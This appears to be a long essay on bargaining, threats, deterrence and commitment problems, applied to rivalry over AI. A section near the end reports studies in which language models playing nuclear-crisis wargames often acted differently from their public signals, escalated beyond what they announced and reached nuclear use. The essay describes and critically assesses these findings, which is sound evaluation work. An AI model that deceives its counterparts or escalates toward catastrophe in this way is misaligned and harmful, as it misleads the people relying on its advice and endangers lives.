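Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, assumed that the parties could bind themselves to threats, and asked which threats they would choose. The disagreement point was fixed in his earlier bargaining model, but here the parties' threats determine it. Each party first chooses, independently, the threat it will carry out if the talks fail. They then bargain, knowing both threats.

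As before, the agreement maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. When the parties are dividing money and care only about how much they get, this means splitting the gain equally. Let T be the total to divide, and let a and b be what A and B get if both carry out their threats. An agreement gains them T − a − b between them. A gets a plus half of that gain, which simplifies to:

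A's share = (T + a − b) / 2

Suppose again that A can do 40 of harm to B but would lose 10 itself, and that B can't threaten anything. Then T is 100, a is −10 and b is −40, so A gets 65 and B gets 35. They reach a deal, so A never does the harm. Without the threat they would have had 50 each. A's threat advantage, the extra share it gets because it can do more harm than it would suffer, is therefore 15, or half the difference between the 40 B would lose and the 10 A would lose.

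If B can also reduce A's payoff by 20 while losing 5 itself, carrying out both threats would leave A with −30 and B with −45. A's share falls to 57.5, and B's rises to 42.5.

Only the difference between a and b affects the shares, so a threat that raises one side's share lowers the other's by the same amount. A is willing to lower its own fallback if this lowers B's by more. It wouldn't threaten an action that would lower B's fallback by 10 and its own by 40, because that would cut its share to 35.

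The model also covers cases where the parties would simply compete if they made no deal. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, describe two hot-dog vendors who choose each day between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1, and if they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Without a deal, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. If the second went to the airport, they would earn $680 in total instead of $400. Each vendor's best threat is to go to the beach, so they start from $300 and $100 and split the extra $280 equally. The first vendor gets the beach to itself and pays the second $160 a day, leaving them with $440 and $240. These threats are warnings, since both vendors would go to the beach anyway if there were no deal. The deal still has to be enforceable,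 because the second vendor would be tempted to take the money and go to the beach.

The bargain in Chicken depends on whether one side or both can make binding threats. When only A had committed itself to racing, B had to give A part of its payoff in return for joint restraint, which left A with 4.5 and B with 1.5. If both can bind themselves before they talk, each threatens to race. The disagreement point is then 0.5 each, and they agree to hold back and get 3 each.

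Threats can waste money even if nobody carries them out, because the means of doing harm may be expensive. In the division of 100, suppose A's threat costs 10 to acquire and B's costs 5. A's threat raises A's share by 15 and B's raises B's share by 7.5, whether or not the other acquires one, so both spend the money. After these costs, A has 47.5 and B has 37.5, but each would have had 50 if neither had armed itself.

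Schelling's cases can end more unequally than Nash's. In Nash's model, A can bind itself to a threat, but it can't also commit to a demand before B does. If A alone could do both, it could demand the whole 100 and almost 40 of B's own money, because B would lose 40 by refusing. The threat doesn't have to hurt B more than it hurts A. Schelling noted that a threat to smash an old car with a new one can succeed if the other driver believes it.

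Nash's assumption that threats are binding removes the problem that made A's demand fail. In 1964, Selten pointed out that Schelling had asked how people can commit themselves to threats and promises, while cooperative game theory had simply assumed that they can (Myerson 2009, *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*). He introduced subgame perfection a year later.

### Bargaining without binding threats

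*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) studies bargainers who can't bind themselves. One party proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal. They take turns until they agree. Delay makes them worse off, so they have a reason to agree.

Suppose the 100 loses a tenth of its value with each round of delay. The proposer offers just enough to make the other party accept now instead of waiting. If a proposer keeps x, the other party could reject the offer, propose next and keep x itself, which is worth 0.9x today. So 100 − x must equal 0.9x, which makes x about 52.6. As the delay between offers gets shorter, the shares approach 50 each. A party that loses less by waiting gets more. If each side instead loses a fixed amount per round, the first proposer gets everything when it loses less than the other party.

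A's ability to do 40 of harm doesn't affect this calculation. After a rejection, A could end the talks and do the harm, but that would leave it with −10, and it can expect about 50 if it keeps bargaining. A therefore never carries out the threat, and B can ignore it.

The same reasoning applies when a party could leave and do business elsewhere. Under the outside-option principle, this alternative changes the terms only if it is better than the deal the party would otherwise get. In the data-centre example, two companies could earn 10 together, or 4 and 2 apart, and an equal split of the gain gave them 6 and 4. If they can earn the 4 and 2 only by ending the talks for good, and delays are short, they should get 5 each, because both prefer 5 to what they would earn by leaving. If the stronger company then finds another partner who would leave it with 6, the weaker one has to match that, and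 the split is 6 and 4 instead of the 7 and 3 that an equal split of the gain would give. The original split of 6 and 4 still applies if the companies keep earning their separate incomes while they talk, because these incomes change how much each loses by waiting.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, compared two approaches to outside options in bargaining. The conventional approach treats the outside option as the disagreement point, so any improvement in it gets the bargainer better terms. The strategic approach predicts that the option matters only if the bargainer would otherwise leave to take it. The results favoured the strategic prediction.

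A later experiment gave the theory less support. In *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied the outside options, the cost of delay, the chance that bargaining would end, and who moved first. The data largely contradicted the game-theoretic predictions, and the outcomes were often wasteful. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. But when the theory predicted a larger difference in behaviour, the actual difference also tended to be larger. Both experiments tested options to leave, so they provide little evidence about threats to do harm.

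When three or more parties bargain, some of them may threaten to make a separate deal. In *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, Ray and Vohra (2024) derive a rule from a set of axioms, and it resembles the outside-option principle. The rule subtracts the disagreement point before dividing the gains, but it uses what a group could get by itself only to limit which agreements are possible.

Threats matter again if the parties can hurt each other between offers, as in a strike or a trade war. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, added this possibility to Rubinstein's model and found that the model can then have several equilibria, so it no longer predicts a single division. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, restored a clear prediction by adding a small chance that each party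 will stubbornly stick to a fixed strategy. A calculating party can then gain by pretending to be stubborn. It can get almost exactly its share from Nash's model if it demands that share in every round, accepts nothing less, and carries out Nash's threat while it waits.

Nash's 65 is therefore a reasonable estimate for A if it has bound itself, or if it can keep up the harm while the dispute lasts and the parties can sign an enforceable contract at the end. If A can only strike a single blow that it would regret, 50 is more likely.

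### The promise that goes with a threat

B has a reason to give in only if giving in will spare it the harm. Schelling noted that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it implies a promise to spare the enemy if it complies. A state that could disarm its rival in a surprise attack may find this promise hard to make, so the rival may decide to strike first, while it still can.

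North Korea's nuclear programme shows how both the threat and the promise can lack credibility. Slantchev argued in 2005 that the United States couldn't credibly threaten to destroy the programme from the air, because it didn't know where all the facilities were and North Korea might have retaliated against Seoul. This left the United States open to blackmail. But North Korea couldn't credibly promise to dismantle the programme in return for payment, because the programme was what made others pay. The United States therefore had little reason to offer anything, although in Slantchev's account the Clinton administration did pay.

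Sometimes both sides want a promise but can't make it binding. A kidnapper may want to release his victim in return for a promise not to go to the police, but the victim has no way to guarantee that he'll keep it. Schelling suggested that the victim could confess to something that would expose him to blackmail, or commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. Removing the means of breaking the promise can be simpler. Two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to make the island useless to both.

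### Refusing every threat

Giving in can also encourage others to make threats. Suppose B meets a series of rivals, each of which can do it 40 of harm but would lose 10 by doing so. Each has committed itself to doing the harm unless B hands over 15. B loses less by giving in to any one of them than by suffering the harm. But B loses 45 by giving in to three of them, and if refusing the first would have deterred the other two, it would have lost only 40. A rival gains 15 if B gives in and loses 10 if B refuses, so it should make the threat only if it thinks the chance that B will give in is above 40 per cent. If every rival knows that B never gives in, none has a reason to threaten it, and B loses nothing by the policy.

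Abreu and Pearce describe a 1989 result that supports this policy. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed that a patient enough player who meets a series of short-term opponents can do about as well as if it could bind itself in advance. The opponents only need to think there is some chance that it is the kind of player who never gives in. A company that gets ransom demands from one group of hackers after another is in roughly this position.

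The result is much weaker if the opponent also expects to be around for a long time. Such an opponent may hesitate to leave a stubborn player alone, because it can't tell whether that player is merely stubborn or also vindictive. If both sides are equally patient, many outcomes are possible, and a reputation for toughness may bring little benefit. In AI, the United States and China are closer to this case, since each can expect to deal with the other for many years.

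A policy of refusal can be hard to believe for the same reason that a threat can. When a committed rival appears, B would rather pay 15 than lose 40. B can make its refusal more convincing by giving up its ability to comply, as a bank does by putting a time lock on its vault. Schelling suggested a law that would immediately confine the friends and relatives of anyone who was kidnapped, so that the kidnapper would have nobody to ask for a ransom, though he admitted it might be impractical. Like other commitments, these precautions work only if they are in place before the rival commits to its threat.

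Never giving in becomes riskier as the possible harm grows. If each rival could do 400 of harm and still asked for only 15, a single threat carried out after a refusal would lose the party about as much as 27 payments. The policy therefore suits a party that could survive the harm if it failed to deter someone.

The policy also doesn't deter a rival that hasn't heard of it, or one that would do the harmful thing anyway. A rival that would act anyway is giving B a warning, and B may lose a lot by refusing to negotiate. If the first hot-dog vendor treated the second vendor's plan to work on the beach as extortion and refused to pay, it would earn $300 a day instead of $440.

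## When deterrent threats are believed and when they work

A party that never gives in to threats hopes its rivals will stop making them. It can also make threats of its own. Deterrence means using a threat to keep someone from doing something they have not yet done. Compellence, a word Schelling introduced in *Arms and Influence* (1966), means using a threat to make someone act, stop or give something up. An AI developer is attempting deterrence if it threatens to retaliate if a rival starts training a larger model, and compellence if it threatens to retaliate unless the rival stops training already under way.

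Schelling thought compellence was usually harder than deterrence. A deterrent threat can stand for years, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, or the target can keep putting off its answer. In 2003, for example, President George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq. A target that complies with a deterrent threat can say it never meant to act anyway, whereas everyone can see when a target gives in to a compellent one. Sechser points out in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that the target of a compellent threat also usually has what the other side wants, so complying means giving it up.

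### What the target has to believe

Suppose B would gain 30 by acting, and A threatens a punishment that would leave B 100 worse off. (The figures in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named study.) If B thinks A will carry out the threat with probability p, B expects to gain 30 − 100p on average by acting. B holds back if this is negative, which happens when p is above 30 per cent. In general, a threat deters if the target's estimate of the probability of punishment, multiplied by the loss from the punishment, is greater than the gain from acting.

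A threat can therefore work even if the target thinks it is probably empty. A harsher punishment can deter B even if B thinks it less likely, but it may also be harder to believe. If A doubles the punishment to 200, B only has to think it 15 per cent likely to be deterred. But if B doubts that A would do anything so drastic, and its estimate falls from 40 per cent to 10, the harsher threat fails where the milder one would have worked.

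The gain from acting also depends on what B expects if it holds back. If B expects to lose 20 by waiting, perhaps because A will use its growing power against it, acting is worth 50 more than waiting, and B is deterred only if it thinks the chance of being punished for acting is above 50 per cent. The threshold is also 50 per cent if B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A will punish it even if it complies, since only the extra risk from acting can deter it.

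So far A has relied on punishment, which means threatening to harm the target if it acts. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder contrasted this with denial, which makes the target expect to fail. Suppose B's gain of 30 is a prize worth 40 minus the 10 B spends on the attempt. If A's defences cut the chance of success below 25 per cent, B should expect to lose by trying, and A doesn't need to threaten punishment as well. For example, a company that protects its AI models well enough to make theft unlikely is using denial, and a government that promises sanctions against thieves is using punishment. Sabotaging a rival's project would also be denial.

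Denial is often easier to believe than punishment, because a party under attack usually wants to defend itself anyway. The two methods also work together. If A's defences cut B's chance of success to one half, B's expected gain falls to 10, and a 10 per cent chance of the punishment is then enough to deter it.

### Showing that a threat is serious

A's threat affects B's belief only if some leaders in A's position would not have made it. Slantchev gives an example in *Military Threats* in which B at first thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that A cares enough about the dispute to fight. Only the more determined half of the leaders B might face would make a threat, and that half includes everyone who would fight, so hearing the threat raises B's estimate to 50 per cent. If B gains 30 by acting and loses 100 if punished, it would have acted without the threat but holds back after hearing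 it.

However, if the threat always worked, leaders who would never fight would make it too, so B's estimate would stay at 25 per cent. To discourage bluffing, B has to resist some of the time, and then it will sometimes fight a leader who meant the threat. Slantchev concludes that a threat can't show determination without some risk of war, even when both sides would have preferred to live with the status quo.

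James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) compares two ways to make a threat more convincing. One is to sink costs, which means spending something the threatener can't recover. Suppose the issue in dispute is worth 50 to a determined A and 20 to a half-hearted one. If A spends 25 at the start, B can conclude that A is determined, because a half-hearted A would lose money even if B gave way at once. The spending doesn't affect whether A would fight, since the money is gone either way. The supermarket chain's warehouse did more, because it also made a price war the chain's best reply. Slantchev suggests that American nuclear missiles in Western Europe may have been close to a pure sunk cost, because they were expensive and would hardly have changed the result of an all-out nuclear war.

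The other way is to tie one's hands by arranging a penalty for backing down, like the house buyer's bet. A avoids the penalty if B gives way or if A carries out the threat.

In Fearon's model, leaders do better by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but tying their hands makes war more likely. Sunk costs are lost even when the threat succeeds, so leaders who care less about the dispute don't make threats. Tying hands hurts leaders only if they back down, so more of them make threats, and some face an opponent who would also rather fight than give in. Leaders don't bluff in either case, because those who are serious choose a sunk cost or a penalty for backing down that is large enough to deter the rest. Slantchev doubts that real leaders can do this. They would need a penalty that makes backing down worse for them than war, and the other side would have to know how large it was.

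### Do voters punish empty threats?

Fearon had proposed a source for such penalties in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down may lose support at home, a loss Fearon called an audience cost. In his model, this loss grows as a crisis goes on, until the leader would rather fight than retreat. If voters can punish their leaders more easily than a dictator's subjects can, threats by democracies should be easier to believe.

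In 1494, for example, Piero de' Medici tried to keep the French army out of Tuscany, found himself without allies, and gave the French king everything he asked for. Florence banished his family and offered a reward for his head. But audience costs can start a war, as Slantchev's account of India's border dispute with China shows. By late 1959 Prime Minister Nehru had called the disputed land a matter of national honour, and the opposition accused him of appeasement whenever he seemed to soften. India's commitment convinced China that he could no longer negotiate. That left China with no peaceful way to get an agreement, and it attacked in October 1962.

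In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz tested whether the public punishes leaders for empty threats. He gave more than a thousand American adults a story in which one country invades its neighbour. In one version, the president said that the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, he threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions and the United States sent no troops, so the only difference was the empty threat. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher among those who read about the threat, and the gap was larger in versions where he had also shown or used force before backing down.

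Later experiments cast doubt on this result. In *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016), Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger pointed out that some people may dislike the president for threatening war at all, and that Tomz's comparison counts them as objecting to the retreat. When they separated the two reactions, they found that earlier experiments had probably overstated how much people care about consistency. Michael Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012) that a president loses much less support if he says that new information changed his mind. A threat therefore does less to commit a leader who can expect to find such an excuse.

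Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard objected in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) that audience costs may hardly matter in real crises. They looked through crises since 1945 for cases in which these costs had shaped what happened, and found almost none. Leaders mostly avoided threats that would leave them no way out. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched what the leader had said, and when they cared about national honour, they did so whether or not the leader had made a threat. Authoritarian opponents also didn't seem to reason about democratic politics in the way the theory requires.

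The experiments and the history are compatible. If leaders know that voters will punish empty threats, they have a reason to keep their threats vague, and historians will find few leaders whom voters punished. This explanation is consistent with the claim that audience costs exist, but it doesn't support the claim that leaders use them to win concessions. Alexander Downes and Sechser tested the second claim more directly in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), and found that threats by democracies were no more successful than threats by other states.

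The public can also punish a leader for escalating. In late 1990, polls showed that most Americans opposed President George H. W. Bush's decision to double American forces in Saudi Arabia. He then offered Iraq direct talks, which Saddam Hussein, in Slantchev's account, saw as a sign that the United States lacked the will to fight. A company's vow to outpace its competitors is likewise less believable if its investors like the vow but its staff or customers would object to the risks of keeping it.

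### Reputation abroad

Other countries are an audience too, and if A backs down now, future rivals may expect it to do so again. President Kennedy feared that if he let the Soviet Union keep its missiles in Cuba after he had warned against them, it would next test him over West Berlin. A leader with this fear may carry out a threat that isn't worth carrying out for the present dispute alone, just as a party that expects a series of blackmailers may refuse to pay the first. If the other side knows this, the threat is credible.

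This argument assumes that rivals draw conclusions from past behaviour. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press examined how leaders had judged their opponents in several crises, including those before the Second World War and over Berlin and Cuba. He found that they paid attention to the opponent's current power and interests and said little about whether it had kept its word before. In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), however, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo used statistics on many disputes and found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges.

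Part of the disagreement may arise because the studies examine different stages of a dispute. By the time leaders discuss an opponent during a crisis, that opponent's reputation may already have influenced their decision to start it. Reputation could then affect who gets challenged even if leaders rarely mention it afterwards. Protecting a reputation would still be a weak reason to fight over something unimportant, since a rival may learn little about how A would act over a vital interest from how A acted over a minor one.

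### Brinkmanship

Some threats would be so terrible to carry out that hardly any penalty for backing down could make it worthwhile. During the Cold War, each superpower could have destroyed the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so neither could easily convince the other that it would start a nuclear war on purpose. Schelling's answer was brinkmanship, or threatening to raise the risk of a disaster that neither side fully controls. If two people who can't swim are in a small boat, neither will believe the other would capsize it deliberately. But one of them can rock the boat, risking an accident, until the other gives way.

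Soviet fighter pilots did something similar over Berlin in 1948 by flying very close to Western transport planes. Shooting the planes down would have been too provocative, but a near miss could turn into a collision. In April a British plane crashed after one of these passes, killing everyone on board. The Soviet Union stopped the passes after Britain sent armed escorts with orders to fire on anything that seemed to threaten the transports.

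The greatest risk of disaster a party will run depends on what it would lose by yielding and what it would lose in the disaster. Suppose A would lose 20 by yielding and 200 in the disaster. A does better to stand firm as long as the risk is below 10 per cent, because its average loss, 200 times the risk, is then less than 20. Daniel Ellsberg, who analysed nuclear strategy at RAND, called this limit the critical risk. If B would lose 30 by yielding and also 200 in the disaster, B's critical risk is 15 per cent. If both know these numbers, A should yield at the start, because it can see that B will accept a higher risk.

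That calculation assumes that B will give way if disaster doesn't happen first. If A thinks there is only an even chance that B will, A may stand firm and still lose the 20, so its limit falls to about 5 per cent.

The limit also applies only to the risk still to come. Suppose each further day of a crisis brings a 2 per cent chance of disaster. That risk lowers A's expected payoff by about 4 for each day it waits, so A will wait another day if it thinks B is at least about 20 per cent likely to give way that day. If A makes the same judgement every morning for ten days, the total risk comes to about 18 per cent. A would not have accepted that total at the outset, but each morning it weighs only the risk of the next day, since the earlier days have passed safely.

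A serious objection is that both sides may misjudge these limits. If A thinks the risk is 5 per cent when it is 15, A will stand firm when by its own standards it should yield. A will make the same mistake if it estimates the loss from disaster at 200 when the true figure is 2,000, since its limit should then be 1 per cent. Developers who can't agree on how likely hurried work is to cause a catastrophe would find it just as hard to work out their limits.

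In Slantchev's account, the United States made this kind of mistake over Cuba in 1962. Kennedy chose a naval blockade because he thought it was the cautious option. His administration didn't know that some of the missiles were already operational, or that the Soviet Union had sent 42,000 troops with tactical nuclear weapons and orders to use them if the Americans invaded. Khrushchev knew this and feared losing control of his own forces. Slantchev thinks American ignorance increased the pressure on Khrushchev, because Kennedy was running a much higher risk than he would have accepted had he known the facts. The United States got most of what it wanted, but the same ignorance could have led it into a nuclear war.

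In Robert Powell's formal models of nuclear crises, published in 1990, the side prepared to run the greater risk doesn't always win. Historians and political scientists have also questioned how often leaders deliberately cut off their own retreat. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no clear case of this in the international crises they studied. Leaders in a crisis mostly try to keep their options open and reduce the danger they share with the other side.

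### Counting threats that worked

To find out how often compellent threats succeed, researchers need a list that includes the failures. Sechser compiled one in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011), which records 210 cases in which one state demanded something of another and threatened force. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), by Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, uses that list to test whether nuclear weapons make such threats more likely to succeed. By their measure, about a fifth of the threats by nuclear states succeeded, and just under a third of those by other states did. After they allowed for other differences between the cases, nuclear states still had no advantage.

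Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation is that nuclear weapons are a poor way to take a disputed territory, and that using them to punish someone for keeping it would do great harm to the user's own interests. They think the weapons may still be useful for deterrence. A threat to use them is easier to believe when the state making it faces destruction.

Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable view of nuclear weapons the same year in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*. In 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises, he found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get its way. But Kroenig compared nuclear states with each other, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compared them with non-nuclear states. A state can also win a crisis by defending what it has, which is a success for deterrence and tells us little about compellence. Kroenig's pairings also come from far fewer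 than 52 crises, so they are not independent tests.

Any record of threats is also a selected sample, because states choose when to make threats and when to defy them. Suppose 100 states would like to attack state A, and A's known strength deters 90 of them. The other 10, the most determined, prepare to attack. A threatens each of them, and 3 back down. A researcher who counts only explicit threats will find a success rate of 30 per cent, although A has deterred 93 of the 100 states. But counting every year without an attack as a success would overstate how well deterrence works, because some states never wanted to attack.

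States also choose how much to demand. Sechser's chapter argues that military power can make threats fail more often, because stronger states ask for more. Suppose a target owns something worth 100, and each side would have an even chance of winning it in a war. The coercer knows only that the target's cost of war is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40. The target will accept any demand up to 50 plus that cost. If war would cost the coercer 30, its best demand is 55, and the target refuses one time in eight. If a better army lowers the coercer's cost to 10, its best demand is 65, and the target refuses three times in eight. The stronger coercer expects to gain more overall, but it looks worse at coercion if judged only by how often its threats succeed.

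For the same reason, a coercer that expects stiff resistance may ask for less and succeed more often. In 1939 Stalin demanded bases, islands and border territory from Finland. He didn't think the Finns would fight, so he hardly moderated his demands. They did fight, and perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died. Finland eventually gave up even more land than he had asked for, but Sechser counts such cases as failed coercion, because the purpose of a threat is to get the concession without fighting.

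Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for selection with statistical methods, and their result held. But no such correction can fully make up for cases that left no record. Nicholas Anderson, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *General Nuclear Compellence* (2019) that nuclear weapons may bring concessions without any explicit threat, for instance because other states adjust their policies when a country acquires them. A list of threats would miss these concessions. The record is therefore good evidence that explicit nuclear threats are not an easy way to take things from others, but much weaker evidence about how much influence nuclear weapons bring overall.

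### Threats between language models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, simulated nuclear crises by having AI language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pairing of the three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games had no deadline within the story and could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

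On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They picked from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Neither saw the other's choices until the turn ended. At the nuclear levels, there was also a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would replace a model's choice with a more extreme one, and only that model knew the accident had happened.

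The models' actions matched their signals about 70 per cent of the time (75 per cent for GPT-5.2, 72 per cent for Claude and 50 per cent for Gemini). Payne counted an action as a match if it was within 50 points of the signal on a hidden scale from −95 to 1,000. This is a loose standard for conventional fighting, because a model could signal border clashes, launch an all-out conventional war and still count as honest. The results by level of conflict are more informative about deception. Claude matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had announced.

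Threats seldom made the other side de-escalate. Payne counted 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 per cent. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285, so the figure mostly describes how opponents responded to one model. Opponents retreated even less often after actual nuclear use. Payne's main text gives a rate of 18 per cent after tactical nuclear strikes, while an appendix gives 4 cases out of 28, or 14 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession in any of the 21 games.

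GPT-5.2's games also show that a reputation for keeping one's word helps with deterrence only when one makes threats. Opponents often rated it as highly credible, but in the games without deadlines they believed it would show restraint, and it lost all four games against the other models. With deadlines, it escalated much further and won six out of eight. When two copies of Claude played each other, they found each other's threats believable but still reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

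These results don't show that deterrence would fail between governments. The rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and a side that gained enough territory won the game. Conceding therefore usually lost a model points, while deaths didn't affect the final score. Some of the instructions also discouraged concessions, for example by telling the models that backing down would lose them their allies. Real leaders may also fear nuclear war in a way that the models did not.

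The 27 per cent figure also needs to be compared with how often opponents de-escalate when nobody has threatened them. Without that comparison, it can't show whether the threats helped, did nothing or made things worse. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which makes it hard to separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. The situation of AI developers is even further from the simulation, because they have customers, investors and regulators, and usually more choices than to escalate or lose ground. The results are more useful as a warning to anyone who wants advice from such models in a crisis, since a model that seems restrained in one test may behave very differently when it has a deadline.

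Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models on a wider range of situations with GT-HarmBench, a set of 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on simple games. They counted how often each model chose the action that would bring the highest total payoff. The models failed to do so 39 per cent of the time. On average, they chose the best action in 77 per cent of Chicken scenarios but only 47 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. Models differed widely in the prisoner's dilemma, where Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98 per cent of cases and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 per cent. Changes to the games, such as adding a mediator, improved the results by up to 31 per cent. Each scenario involved a single decision, so the models could not make a threat, see whether the other side believed it, and then decide whether to carry it out.

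## Why a promise not to exploit a lead is hard to believe

A country that is about to pull far ahead in AI may want to reassure its rivals by promising not to use its lead against them. Even if the promise is sincere, the country would have to keep it at a time when its rivals could do little to punish it for cheating. The rivals know this while they are still strong enough to fight. Political scientists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI.

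### Why war needs explaining

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost each of them 10. (The figures in this section are illustrative.) Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops states from agreeing on such a division. That a state may expect to gain from war doesn't explain it, because the state could gain more from a deal. The lack of a world government to prevent war doesn't explain why anyone would choose such an expensive way to settle a dispute.

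Fearon gave three possible answers. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength or determination that the other doesn't, and has a reason to lie about them. Before the war of 1904–05, Russian leaders thought Japan was much weaker than it was. Japan couldn't correct them, because the Russians had no reason to believe its claims, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan. The second is that the states can't divide what they are fighting over, such as a throne. Fearon found this less convincing, because they could usually take turns or compensate the loser. The third is the commitment problem, in which a bargain both sides would prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it.

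*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems too. Two states could hold a lottery for the prize with the same odds as a war, and both would avoid the damage of fighting. But the loser might refuse to accept the result.

Powell also doubted that hidden information could explain every war. After several years of civil war, both sides usually have a good idea of each other's strength, yet many civil wars last much longer. In 1939, Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

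War doesn't always follow when nobody can enforce a deal, either. *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) models a state that can withdraw its offer after the other side has accepted. The state keeps to the deal, even though acceptance reveals that the other side would find war costly, because its first demand was already the most that such an opponent would accept. A promise is more likely to be broken when something changes before it has to be kept, as military power does in Powell's model.

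### When one side is growing stronger

Two sides divide a prize in every period. Either can start a war to win the whole prize for good, and neither can bind itself to a future division. Both know everything about each other, including how their strength will change.

Suppose the prize is worth 1 in each period, and a payoff in the next period is worth 0.9 times the same payoff today, so the whole stream of prizes is worth 10. The declining side would win a war with probability 0.5 now, but only 0.2 from the next period on. For simplicity, assume a later war would not reduce the total payoff.

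If the declining side fights now, it can expect half of 10, which is 5, minus the cost of the war. If it waits, the rising side can give it at most the whole of today's prize, which is 1. From the next period, the rising side could get 8 on average by fighting, so it will never settle for less. That leaves at most 2 for the declining side, which is worth 1.8 today. In general, if W is the value of the whole stream, M is what the rising side could get by fighting in the next period, and δ is the discount factor (here 0.9), then:

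Best peaceful deal = 1 + δ(W − M) = 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 8) = 2.8

The declining side therefore attacks if war would cost it less than 2.2. This is a preventive attack, one made now because the attacker expects its rival to be stronger later.

If fighting now would reduce each side's payoff by 1, each would expect 4 from a war. If they could commit to sharing the prize equally for ever, each would get 5. The rising side would gladly agree to this today, but in the next period it could get 8 by breaking the agreement, and the declining side can foresee this.

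Fearon stressed that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Before 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia could have promised not to, but Austria would have had no way to hold it to the promise. Fearon thought this fear made Germany more willing to risk a war, though he doubted that it caused the war by itself.

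The declining side has less reason to attack when the shift in power is small or slow. If its chance of winning fell only to 0.4, the rising side could get 6 by fighting later. The best deal would be worth 4.6 to the declining side, which would attack only if war cost it less than 0.4. If its chance fell to 0.2 in equal steps over three periods, it could receive the whole prize three times before its share shrank. That could be worth up to about 4.2, so an attack would be certain only if war cost it less than about 0.8. A slow shift gives the rising side more time to make concessions that keep its rival peaceful.

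Later war costs can change the result in either direction. If a later war would cost the rising side 1, the rising side could get only 7 by fighting and could credibly offer more now. The declining side would then attack now only at a cost below 1.3, down from 2.2. But if the later war would cost the declining side 1, a rising side that could dictate terms would leave it with only 1 of the 10. The declining side would then attack now at any cost below 3.1.

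Powell showed that the same reasoning covers two other situations. If whoever strikes first has better odds, a state that waits gives its rival that advantage. And if what a state concedes is itself a source of strength, as the Golan Heights would be, the concession makes the next demand harder to refuse. Finland faced this danger in 1939, when Stalin asked for islands that he could have used to press for more. A rising state can also give away some of its new strength so that its rival has less to fear. European powers that gained territory sometimes let others make matching gains for this reason. A country that leads in AI could similarly share its technology, although this might help its rival overtake it.

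### Signals of restraint

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry that rivals will expect American AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for the United States to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. They focus on the government because it would be the one to exploit such a lead, and because foreign officials may not distinguish it from American companies. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as a sign of American state power.

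They describe two reasons why a US promise not to exploit a lead in AI is hard to believe. The power shift problem is that a penalty that would restrain the United States today might not restrain it after AI has made it much richer and stronger. The type shift problem is that the people who made the promise may leave office, or may change their minds once dominance is within reach.

In their signalling games, State A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but State B doesn't. A sends a signal, then B decides whether to attack. If B waits, A gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit B. Suppose each side loses 20 in a preventive war, and B loses 100 if A exploits it. An aggressive A gains 50 from exploiting B, while a restrained A gains nothing. If B doesn't attack and A doesn't exploit B, both get 0.

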